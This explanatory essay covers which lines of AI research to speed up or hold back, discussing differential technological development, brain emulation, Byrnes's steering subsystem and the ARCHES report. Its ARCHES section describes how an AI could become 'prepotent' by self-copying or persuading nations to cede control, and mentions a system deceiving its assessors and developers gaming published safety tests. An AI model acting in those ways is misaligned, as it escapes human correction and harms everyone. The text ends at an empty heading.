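# Which directions of AI research to avoid and which to strengthen to reduce the risks of general AI

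## Why the order of AI research might matter

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some researchers regard it as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others expect great benefits from it, and many expect both. One option between stopping AI research and letting all of it proceed is to favour some kinds of research and hold back others, so that the means of controlling general AI exist before general AI does.

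In their call for papers, the organisers of a conference at Oxford in December 2012 asked, among other things, which lines of AI research ought to be pursued most and which ought to be "de-emphasized or avoided". The philosopher Vincent Müller, who ran the academic side of the conference with Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the outcome in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014). The conference was held alongside the fifth annual meeting of researchers trying to build general AI, and most of the 150 or so people at that meeting attended both. Müller thought that even a small chance of extinction, say 3 per cent, was reason enough to research the risks, since nobody would stay on a plane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing.

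The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11, and nine papers reached the special journal issue that Müller's editorial introduces. Going by his summaries, the papers contained little about which research to avoid. Two dealt with forecasting. In one, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues tested five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Five dealt with the values of a future AI. For instance, Miles Brundage found serious limits in the idea of giving a machine an ethics, while András Kornai argued that a sufficiently rational machine would come to understand morality by itself. Anders Sandberg discussed whether a computer copy of a brain could suffer or have rights. Steve Omohundro came closest to an answer, calling for AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. By Müller's account, none of the nine compared several lines of research to work out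 which should come first.

### Differential technological development

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because the world has too many independent powers and too little surveillance to enforce a ban everywhere. An imperfect ban is enough for some technologies, but a single breach could be fatal with others, such as a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild. He thought people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps the order. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies, and he called this differential technological development. In biology, it means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before new biological warfare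 agents. A development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral.

When Bostrom applied the idea to AI, he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, which looks odd today. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help against the dangers of molecular nanotechnology, while early nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would still count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders how much such lists reflect the worries of their time, which around 2002 meant nanotechnology. He also finds a gap in Bostrom's reasoning, since superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

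In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means putting insight that reduces risk ahead of insight that increases it, so that wisdom and the understanding of risks grow faster than technological power. For AI, the argument is that building a safe general AI requires knowing both how to build general AI and how to give it safe goals, while building an unsafe one requires only the first. An advance in capability without a matching advance in safety therefore brings unsafe general AI closer. In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to care more about the order of progress than its overall speed. Growth must level off at some physical limit, so reaching that limit sooner matters much less for the far future than for the next few decades.

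In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) present a version of this argument for funders and governments. Their model is climate policy, which promoted low-emission technologies sooner than the market would have. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, a defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying it, and a substitute delivers similar benefits with less risk. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws partly on the same work, gives carbon capture at power stations as an example of a safety technology and clean energy as a substitute. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend, is a safety technology under this scheme. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if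 powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe.

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", and they have weakened their claims since the first draft. The original version of *Differential technology development* proposed a "principle" for responsible innovation. The 2023 revision offers one lens among several for generating options that then need wider consideration. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also changed the name.

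Sandberg mainly favours speeding up protective technology, partly because holding back a dangerous technology requires almost everyone to refrain. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty laboratories judge independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful release for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named this effect the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective work. If each of twenty funders independently has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing the value of a safety project, the chance that at least one pays for it is also about 64 per cent.

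### The gap between danger and safeguard

The order of AI research might matter because a dangerous capability could arrive before the safeguard against it. In a hypothetical case where the capability arrives in year 10 and the safeguard in year 12, people are unprotected for two years. If there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in each unprotected year, the chance over both years is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

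If a research project brings the safeguard forward by three years, the safeguard arrives in year 9. If some of the project's results also help developers build stronger AI and bring the danger forward by one year, the danger arrives in year 9 too, and the gap closes. If a project instead speeds up the whole field evenly and brings both forward by one year, the danger arrives in year 9 and the safeguard in year 11. People are still exposed for two years, starting one year earlier.

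A project that brings the safeguard forward by *s* years and the danger by *d* years shortens the gap between them by *s* − *d* years, down to a minimum of zero. When *d* is larger than *s*, the gap grows, whatever the project's purpose. For example, safety research that brings the safeguard forward by one year and the danger by two lengthens a two-year gap to three years. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent for each year of the gap, the total risk rises from 19 to 27 per cent.

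The example's single pair of dates doesn't show that the project that closes the gap also gives everyone else, including legislators, a year less to prepare. The example also leaves out that a safeguard protects people only if it is used properly. Sandberg cites the coded locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The government had made the locks mandatory, but the military resented them, fitted them late, and may have kept the codes set to a row of zeros for years.

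A project deserves credit only for the time it gains over what others would have done without it, a consideration usually called replaceability. In the earlier example, a project moved the safeguard from year 12 to year 9. If a rival team would have finished the same safeguard work in year 11, the project gained only two years instead of three. The same correction applies to harm. If other developers would have found the capability-raising results four months later, the project brought the danger forward by four months instead of a year. Its net effect is then to remove 20 months of exposure, compared with 24 in the simple sum.

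The argument that someone else will do the research anyway is easy to misuse. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published the essay *The future of AI is already written* in 2025. The essay treats it as certain that AI agents, which pursue goals by planning and acting over many steps, will replace workers. On this view, people can only hasten the change or wait for others to do so. Luke Drago answers in *Technocalvinism* that very few people can advance the frontier of AI research, and he cites the billion dollars that Meta offered one researcher. Companies do not offer that much to people they can easily replace. He adds that a company so sure of the outcome would not need to recruit. Moreover, one researcher who leaves a crowded field may change its pace by only a few weeks, but a hundred who leave together could change it by more.

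Disputes over particular kinds of AI research keep returning to a handful of tests, of which the gap and replaceability are the most general:

- Does the work bring protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward (order of arrival)?
- How far does research done for safety also make AI systems more capable (capability spillover)?
- How soon would others have done the work anyway, and how little work does the field receive relative to its importance (replaceability and neglect)?
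- Can people understand what the research produces well enough to check it?
- If the work turns out to be a mistake, can people undo it?

Neglect is on the list because, as Sandberg observes, the first investigations of a new area often yield a great deal and later ones need ever more effort. Extra money therefore changes the pace of research most where few people work. He takes it as a good sign when a protective technology is unglamorous. He also gives the clearest case for reversibility. When the worry about a technology is that its effects are permanent, a simple way of undoing them helps, and people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on that.

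### The objection from ignorance

Müller doubted whether anyone could yet do rigorous work on the risks of general AI, because researchers were trying to identify and control those risks before they knew what form the technology would take. Proposals to make a superintelligence friendly, or to confine it, assume that it will be an agent with goals, rather like a person, but it might have no goals and no individuality. Intelligence does not lie on a single scale, so calling a future system intelligent conveys little about it. If the system is far more intelligent than people, they may never understand it. Müller feared that the whole effort would look "more like theological speculation than like science". A funder who does not know roughly what a danger is cannot tell what would make it arrive sooner, and so cannot apply the order-of-arrival test.

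There is some historical support for the objection. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells the story, asks what hope others have if Cold War censors could not see the military value of stealth. In hindsight, Müller's editorial contains another example. It cites critics of AI and cognitive scientists whose arguments indicated that AI was unlikely to develop towards full agency. Companies now build and sell AI agents. A funder who had trusted those arguments in 2014 would have had good reason to spend nothing on the safety of agents.

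Nielsen has a similar doubt, because people disagree about whether a technology protects even when they know what it does. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought it would free the United States to strike first and so make nuclear war more likely. An attacker can also benefit from a vaccine by withholding it from the other side. Some informed people have told Nielsen that connecting brains to computers is "obviously" defensive, and others that it is "obviously" offensive. Alignment research has the same problem. Nielsen, like many others, thinks some of it has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. He recommends that independent people reassess each line of work at regular intervals.

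Müller replied briefly that cautious progress is better than nothing. A reader gave a fuller answer in a forum discussion of Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper, *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon intelligence explosion*. The reader reworded their point to say that people must make predictions even when they are uncertain, because deciding not to fund AI safety research already implies that AI is not near. The argument is right that funders must act on some prediction, but it does not show whether they can predict better than chance.

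Sandberg suggests that foresight works in three situations. The first is when the risk follows from what defines the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be more destructive. The second is when a technology improves in small steps, so that experience with weaker versions carries over. He thought it very foreseeable that large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, would enable new kinds of scam and disinformation. The third is when a technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects, as happened with cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reports a compatible finding that regulation has tended to go better where people understand how the harm is caused, even if the technology is new.

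Waiting for more knowledge also has a drawback. The same article describes a tension, recognised by scholars since the 1970s, between the conditions under which society learns about a technology's risks and those under which it can still control them. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology.

Müller's objection is therefore strongest against verdicts on designs that nobody has built, and weaker against judgements about methods in current use, because researchers can measure some of their effects. There are many more such methods now than in 2014, when he wrote. Nearly all work in AI then went into specialised systems, and general AI was a topic for philosophers and a small community of enthusiasts.

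### The objection that nobody can steer research

Even if someone knows which research is dangerous, it may be impossible to do anything about it. According to Mechanize's essay, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and bans and subsidies only delay the inevitable. The evidence is mostly historical. Inventors often arrive at the same invention independently, and the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Societies sometimes give up a technology, but according to the essay they do so only when they have a substitute. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but states built nuclear weapons because those had no substitute.

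Drago replies that the convergence is looser than this. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and nothing in engineering requires people to develop cyberattacks before defences against them. He also thinks the thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say afterwards that any technology people held back was not decisive. His best positive example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years while it could not compete with fossil fuels. Sandberg explains that the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent, and early subsidies pay for the first doublings.

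Solar power is an encouraging precedent but an easy one. It does the same job as coal, so nobody has to give anything up to switch, and the harm from coal built up slowly enough to leave decades for the change. Drago concedes that AI may not allow that much time. Still, the strategy can work without full control. Mechanize grants in its essay that people can delay a technology, and in the invented example, delaying the danger by two years while keeping the safeguard on schedule would have been enough. The disagreement is over the essay's stronger claim that the order will stay the same, and a few historical cases on each side will not settle it. Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*, describing the prominent debates about AI's future as subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes.

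Sandberg's survey of past attempts to restrain technology falls between the two positions. None of the bans he examined worked completely. They worked better when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide and enforce. They worked worse when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as the US government found when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. AI has features of both, since training the largest models takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide, but demand is enormous and the code is easy to copy. Sandberg also observes that research is easier to restrain than the use of a finished technology, which matters for choosing between research directions. This is because most researchers work in the open, for institutions that obey the law, and depend on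 grants and reputation.

Nielsen argues that markets supply safety very well when customers bear an immediate and obvious risk. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered from three crashes in its first year of service, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets fail to supply safety when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear, is hard to measure, or spreads thinly over everyone. Existential risk from AI fits most of that description, and no customer can react after an existential catastrophe. A company can charge immediately for a more capable system, but most of the benefit of a lower risk of extinction goes to people who will never be its customers.

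Earlier problems of this kind, such as damage to the ozone layer, required arrangements outside the market, often a mix of government action and open collaboration. For dangerous technology in general, Nielsen suggests taxing risk, creating investment funds that back only protective work, and finding ways to found new research fields faster. He says he has made little progress on how to achieve any of this. Sandberg is somewhat more hopeful about the politics, at least for the half of the strategy that speeds up desirable technology. People fiercely resist threats to cut a field's funding, but new money for such technology excites them, and academics follow money readily, in his view perhaps too readily.

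## Brain emulation and brain-inspired AI

In 2014, Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* and, more briefly, in an article for The Conversation that some routes to general AI would be safer than others. One route is to design the AI with little or no help from biology. Another is brain-inspired (or neuromorphic) AI, in which researchers borrow some of the brain's principles and fill in the rest with their own engineering. A third is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer copy of one particular person's brain. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices, photograph the slices under microscopes and use software to trace the connections between neurons. They would then combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very large computer.

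### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom preferred AI designed from scratch to brain-inspired AI because designing it would be more likely to force programmers to understand what they were building. He wanted the developers of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it grew more intelligent, which is hard if they have copied a mechanism they only half understand. He objected for the same reason to brute-force methods, such as using enormous computing power to evolve programs by variation and selection.

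Emulation requires no deep new theory either, but a good enough copy would keep the original person's beliefs, desires and personality. Eth (2017) explains in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that it would therefore have human safeguards such as compassion, if the person had them. Brain-inspired AI would have the brain's messiness without those safeguards, so Bostrom ranked it as the most dangerous of the three. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve. It falls at first as designs become more like the brain, because messier systems are harder to align, then rises above its starting point once designs are similar enough to the brain to have human values.

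Researchers would learn how the brain works from the scans and neuron models that emulation requires, and brain-inspired AI needs only part of that knowledge. Bostrom expected emulation projects to yield brain-inspired AI before they yielded even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. A funder who supports emulation because it is safe might therefore get brain-inspired AI, the least safe kind, instead.

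According to Eth, Bostrom also doubted emulation because the architecture of the human brain limits how far an emulation could be improved, so AI designed from scratch would eventually be more powerful. If emulation came first, humanity would still have to face that AI, and would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom leaned towards designing AI from scratch, although in his article he considered the most attractive route to be an indirect one, in which people first improve human intelligence and institutions.

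The ranking depends on what designing AI from scratch involves. Bostrom had in mind a mathematical approach that starts from first principles. Developers of today's large language models instead train neural networks with huge amounts of data and computing power, and only partly understand the results. His objection to brute force applies to this method more than his praise for first principles does.

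### Adding up the two transitions

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent if emulation comes first, 60 per cent if brain-inspired AI comes first, and 40 per cent if nobody speeds up either. A funder is considering paying for faster brain scanning, which would lead to emulation first with probability *p* and to brain-inspired AI first otherwise. The risk with this funding is 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 − 0.4*p*, so the funding reduces the risk only if *p* is more than one half.

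Now suppose that a world with emulations still faces a 25 per cent risk later, when someone builds more powerful AI from scratch. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, so the emulation path carries a total risk of 40 per cent, the same as leaving scanning alone. Funding scanning would then not reduce the risk even if emulation were certain to come first, and any chance of getting brain-inspired AI instead would make the funding harmful.

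Eth replies that emulated people would make the later transition safer. Society could choose intelligent and ethical people to copy. With enough hardware, the copies could think about 1,000 times faster than biological people, according to an estimate he cites from the economist Robin Hanson. They could also give an AI far more examples and feedback from which it might learn human values. If these advantages cut the later risk from 25 to 10 per cent, the total risk of the emulation path would be 28 per cent, and pushing for emulation would reduce the overall risk whenever *p* was above 62.5 per cent.

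Eth also expects the arrival of emulation itself to be fairly safe. The world already contains billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken over, and psychiatrists have some experience of recognising antisocial people.

Hanson's work partly supports and partly undermines Eth's argument. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do almost all the work and firms copy whoever is most profitable. Eth concedes that profit would then probably matter more than ethics in deciding who gets copied, and that fiercer competition might lead firms to neglect safeguards when they build AI from scratch. If this raised the later risk to 40 per cent, the total risk on the emulation path would be 52 per cent, and pushing scanning would be a mistake whatever the value of *p*.

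### Probes that favour emulation

Since most work towards emulation also helps brain-inspired AI, Eth looked for a technology that would help emulation more. He chose nanoscale neural probes, which did not yet exist. These tiny devices would sit inside a living brain and record activity within large numbers of cells and synapses at once. He argues that much of the brain's processing happens at that scale and involves many chemicals as well as electrical signals. Electron microscopes show only the structure of dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes on single cells cover too few of them. An emulation has to reproduce these small-scale details, but brain-inspired AI can often do without them because engineers can replace a part they do not understand with an algorithm of their own.

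Probes would also speed up brain-inspired AI relative to AI designed from scratch, which seems to defeat the purpose. Eth answers that emulation and brain-inspired AI rely on similar knowledge and so would probably arrive close together, and a gain of a few years is more likely to change which technology arrives first when the two are close. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that probes bring emulation forward by six years and brain-inspired AI by three. If brain-inspired AI was due in year 20 and emulation in year 22, emulation now arrives first, in year 16. If AI designed from scratch is due in year 10, it arrives first with or without probes. Probes make the outcome worse if AI designed from scratch was due in year 18 and emulation in year 30, because brain-inspired AI then arrives first, in year 17.

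Like Sandberg, Eth would rather speed up a neglected protective technology than hold back a whole field. He thinks holding back neuroscience would leave it to less careful researchers. But his case works only if probes are close to essential for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that automated scanning of dead brains, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could supply enough detail. If they were right, probes would have much less special value.

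There is now commercial interest in putting nanoparticles into the brain, though for a different purpose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports on a company whose system for connecting brains to computers involves snorting the particles.

### Why partial success may be worse than none

The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), by the forum writer TsviBT, extends Bostrom's worry about spillover. TsviBT agrees that a true emulation would be very valuable, since an emulated person could increase their own intelligence and perhaps prevent an AI catastrophe. But TsviBT argues that a project that solved between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would do harm, because AI developers could use what it had discovered about how brains produce intelligence, and that most projects will stop short of full success.

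The argument assumes that researchers will understand some parts of the brain before others. They understand fast electrical signals fairly well, but learning involves slower changes in synapses, cell shapes and gene activity, over hours or days. Where they cannot measure these changes, they will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning and train the model until it works. Training a system to be useful is much easier than making it think like a human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away from human behavior, because it does not learn the way humans do. Other developers could take the parts that worked, enlarge them and train them further.

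TsviBT considers several ways around this. A secret project would have to prevent leaks for many years. Copying a brain without learning anything about it is impractical, and tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. A model of only the brain's electrical activity would not reveal how the brain learns, but it could not form new concepts or lasting memories, so it would be about as useful as an existing language model.

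One reader objected that AI companies are raising capabilities without emulation, so leaks would hardly matter. TsviBT answered that the plan assumes an emulated person can do something important that existing AI cannot. If so, the project will have put that ability into a computer some time before the emulation is finished, and others can take it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but it is weaker against someone who wants them because people would trust them, since they could then be worth having even if AI were equally capable.

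The startup Flourish could already use such leaks. It is valued at $2.5 billion and hopes to build brain-inspired AI that uses much less power than large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). TsviBT says one of the company's neuroscientists wants to collect brain data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

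### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the nonprofit Astera Institute, agrees with TsviBT about projects that aim for complete emulation. But he objects to judging neuroscience as a whole, because some parts of the brain matter mainly for building AI and others for aligning it. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series he last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

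The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life and improves with learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains what the genes build in, such as hunger, fear of heights and the drives behind love and guilt. It sends the learning subsystem reward signals that shape what an animal learns to do. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards gaining status, while the two animals' learning algorithms are roughly similar. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can learn to play either chess or Go well, depending on what its designers reward.

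Someone who copied only the learning subsystem would have to supply the drives. Byrnes expects developers to add drives that an AI needs to become competent, such as curiosity, and drives that serve their own purposes, such as increasing a company's bank balance. They would not need to include compassion. He cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not depend on the usual social instincts, since they understand the world well but seem to lack some of those instincts. He therefore expects brain-like AI, by default, to have human-like abilities without human-like motives.

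The order of discovery therefore matters within neuroscience too. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes recommends working out the steering subsystem first, particularly the circuits behind human social instincts, and the learning subsystem as long afterwards as possible. But he says that almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms currently study the cortex and other learning areas. The cortex is also easier to understand because it is fairly uniform, whereas the steering subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons that each do something different. Byrnes told TsviBT that specialists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, even 2,000 groups would take two centuries.

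Byrnes therefore supports connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has already learned, and little about how the animal learned it. Researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he thinks a bigger map would add little that AI developers could use. A map of the steering subsystem would help much more, because the wiring there implements the drives. He admits that researchers would still need theory and further experiments to work out which cells produce compassion.

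Marblestone and Payne make a similar proposal in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They complain that the pieces of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. A reader of TsviBT's essay similarly worried that the most promising methods of fine imaging might reach only the outer layers of the brain. Another reader replied that ultrasound might eventually go deeper.

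Byrnes applies a version of the replaceability test to decide what to publish. Some researchers publish an idea because alignment requires it, without noticing that building general AI requires it too. In that case, someone else would have published it before general AI arrived, so releasing it early mainly speeds up AI. By contrast, people can build general AI without research on what an AI should be rewarded for, so that research might never happen unless someone does it for the sake of alignment. He accepts that such work could still speed up AI slightly, and thinks the weight researchers give to that harm should be "high but not infinite".

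TsviBT doubts that anyone can apply this rule reliably. Many researchers have promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration, with bad results, and funders could not tell in advance which promises were sound. TsviBT compares this to shopping at a used-car lot that probably has a good deal, without being able to tell which car it is. Research that is safe to publish may also be too far from the core of intelligence to solve alignment. For instance, it might not explain whether a mind that rewrites itself would keep its values.

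Byrnes answers that nobody demands such an explanation before handing the world to the next generation, whose decisions are equally unpredictable. TsviBT replies that the next generation will be human and so will share human values, whereas researchers would have to create those values in an AI. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it is also a reason to study how the human brain produces those values, as Byrnes recommends.

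### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The work consists of recording the activity of living brains, mapping their wiring, and building computer models from both. Progress is greatest in small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
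| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, for about ten worms | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | some feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | parts of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | rough tests of feasibility |

Models of the human brain are very rough. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan and gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real neuron has.

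Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map, published in the 1980s, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more complex, and checking the computer's tracing of a single one can take a person 40 hours or more. At that rate, checking the whole mouse brain would take about 2.8 billion hours. A Google program called PATHFINDER reduces human checking about 80-fold, which would cut the total to about 35 million hours. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

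Recording brain activity is the harder problem. No one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain, and the best attempt in worms captured about half. Schons expects that recording individual cells across a whole mammalian brain will remain infeasible for now, so researchers will have to infer activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue. Eth's probes were meant to record this activity directly.

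Schons gives an optimistic estimate of about $1 billion for a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He adds that the cost could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The human emulation would probably combine data from many people instead of copying one person. That weakens the safety argument for emulation, since Eth wanted society to choose whom to copy and placed a generic human brain somewhere between an emulation and brain-inspired AI.

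### Whether emulation would come in time

Schons took up emulation mainly hoping to make AI safer, but he is now less sure that it would, given how fast AI is developing. The 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, by djbinder, makes the case against in more detail. It puts general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date for human emulation. Even with general AI to help, emulation would take at least another six months, and more likely over a year, because neurons take months to mature in the laboratory and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain.

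By djbinder's estimate, one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and think at one to five times human speed. An hour of its work would therefore cost at least 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. If this is right, early emulations could not provide the thousandfold speed-up that Eth hoped for.

The memo finds emulation useful mainly if a worldwide halt to AI development gives it time to catch up. Spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, which helps only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those nine days. If emulation takes 12 months and the halt has a constant chance of failing each month, the chance of a collapse in those nine days is at most 0.9 per cent. The memo uses 0.3 per cent. It assumes a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and that emulations are useful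 during it, and supposes that having them in time would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 0.003, 0.01 and 0.1 gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance of a useful halt were 10 per cent instead of 1, the money would do ten times as much good.

The disagreement over spillover also matters most during the halt. A reader of TsviBT's essay argued that once governments had banned research on general AI, emulation would be the safest thing to fund. TsviBT replied that emulation research is itself research on general AI and would undermine the ban. In the memo, djbinder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day, mostly because neuroscience has contributed so little to recent progress in AI. TsviBT attributes that small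 contribution to neuroscience not having got very far yet. If that is right, its past contribution is a poor guide to what a nearly successful emulation project would reveal.

A reader of Byrnes's post on connectomics suggested that even a slow emulation could be useful, because an AI could study it to infer human values. The memo replies that language models already contain a rich picture of human values, and that researchers can interview people. However, an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Byrnes wants to study human drives to close that gap, which does not require a finished emulation. The memo grants that neuroscience could yield findings about reward circuits long before anyone completes one.

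Byrnes's preferred project would also come too late if general AI arrives in five to ten years. It would deliver a basic wiring map of a human brain in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. But Byrnes thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that superintelligence is still more than 20 years away.

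## Rating existing research fields for their effect on human survival

Brain emulation and its rivals are mostly technologies that nobody has built yet. Graduate students and funders more often have to choose between fields that already exist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how each of 29 directions of AI research could raise or lower the risk of human extinction. It does not rank them, but five months later Andrew Critch published his own scores for ten fields and gave the lowest to work that many alignment researchers considered central.

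### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and people could not then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive wanted to. Altering the course of the change does not count as stopping it. They use this concept so that their analysis does not depend on superintelligence, because an AI system could be dangerous without surpassing people at everything.

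An AI system might become prepotent by outperforming all the world's scientists and engineers combined, by copying itself and using up resources faster than people could react, or by persuading nations to give up control of their resources. Any one of these abilities might be enough, just as a virus can kill an animal by getting past its immune system without surpassing the animal in any other way.

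People could in principle survive prepotent AI. But they need a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and foods, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Critch and Krueger therefore expect that a prepotent system built without great care would probably leave the Earth unfit for people.

The definition partly answers Müller's complaint that researchers assumed a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, because it assumes nothing about a system's design. It also covers a catastrophe that many systems cause together. However, it describes what a system does after release, so a developer cannot use it to recognise a prepotent system beforehand. Critch and Krueger list failing to recognise such a system among the ways a catastrophe might happen.

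### Listing harms beside benefits

The 29 directions are sorted by how many people and AI systems they involve. Twelve concern one person and one system, eight concern one person with several systems, five concern several people sharing a system, and four concern several people with several systems. Results from the simple cases should help researchers with the complicated ones. But deployment can fill the world with interacting people and systems before anyone understands how they interact, because companies will sell many copies of an AI system once researchers know how to make it serve one person well.

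Each direction therefore comes with a discussion of side effects. Critch and Krueger cite a 2018 proposal that peer reviewers in computer science should require authors to discuss harms as well as benefits. The proposal compared the field to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of its treatments. Critch and Krueger kept the directions that might do harm, since dropping them would have left "a very empty document".

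Their entry on calibrated confidence reports uses every part of the template. An AI system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the statements it rates as 90 per cent likely are true. The entry begins with a human analogy in which Bob sells Alice an investment that he says has a 99 per cent chance of doubling. She discovers that only 65 per cent of the earlier investments he rated above 95 per cent doubled, so she ignores his figure. Charlie, who has no track record, makes the same claim, and Alice distrusts him too once she learns that he has done almost no market research.

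The next item in the template is a scenario in which the research would prevent a catastrophe. In this scenario, developers about to release a powerful system could ask for a reliable estimate of the chance that it is misaligned or prepotent. They could also make a system shut down or act cautiously whenever it is unsure that its decisions suit people.

Critch and Krueger also describe benefits to other research. A system that can tell when it is unsure can call for human oversight then, and can save scarce human feedback for the questions where it would learn most. Under "actionability", they list existing work to build on, such as methods for measuring uncertainty in neural networks. They warn that perfect calibration may be impossible, because every model of the world is partly wrong. In one example they cite, a system with mistaken starting assumptions misjudges when to let a person switch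 it off.

According to the entry, better confidence reports could have the side effect of speeding up AI development generally, and could then fail on the most powerful systems, perhaps because such a system could plan to deceive the people assessing it.

The template requires researchers to describe how harm could occur, which few did in 2020. It does not require them to estimate the likelihood or size of that harm, so a reader learns that a project could hasten both the safeguard and the danger, but not which it would hasten more. Some entries do lead to practical advice. For example, if researchers publish every automated safety test, developers may learn to pass the tests without making their systems safe, so Critch and Krueger recommend withholding some tests for use in the final decision on release.

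### Critch's ten scores

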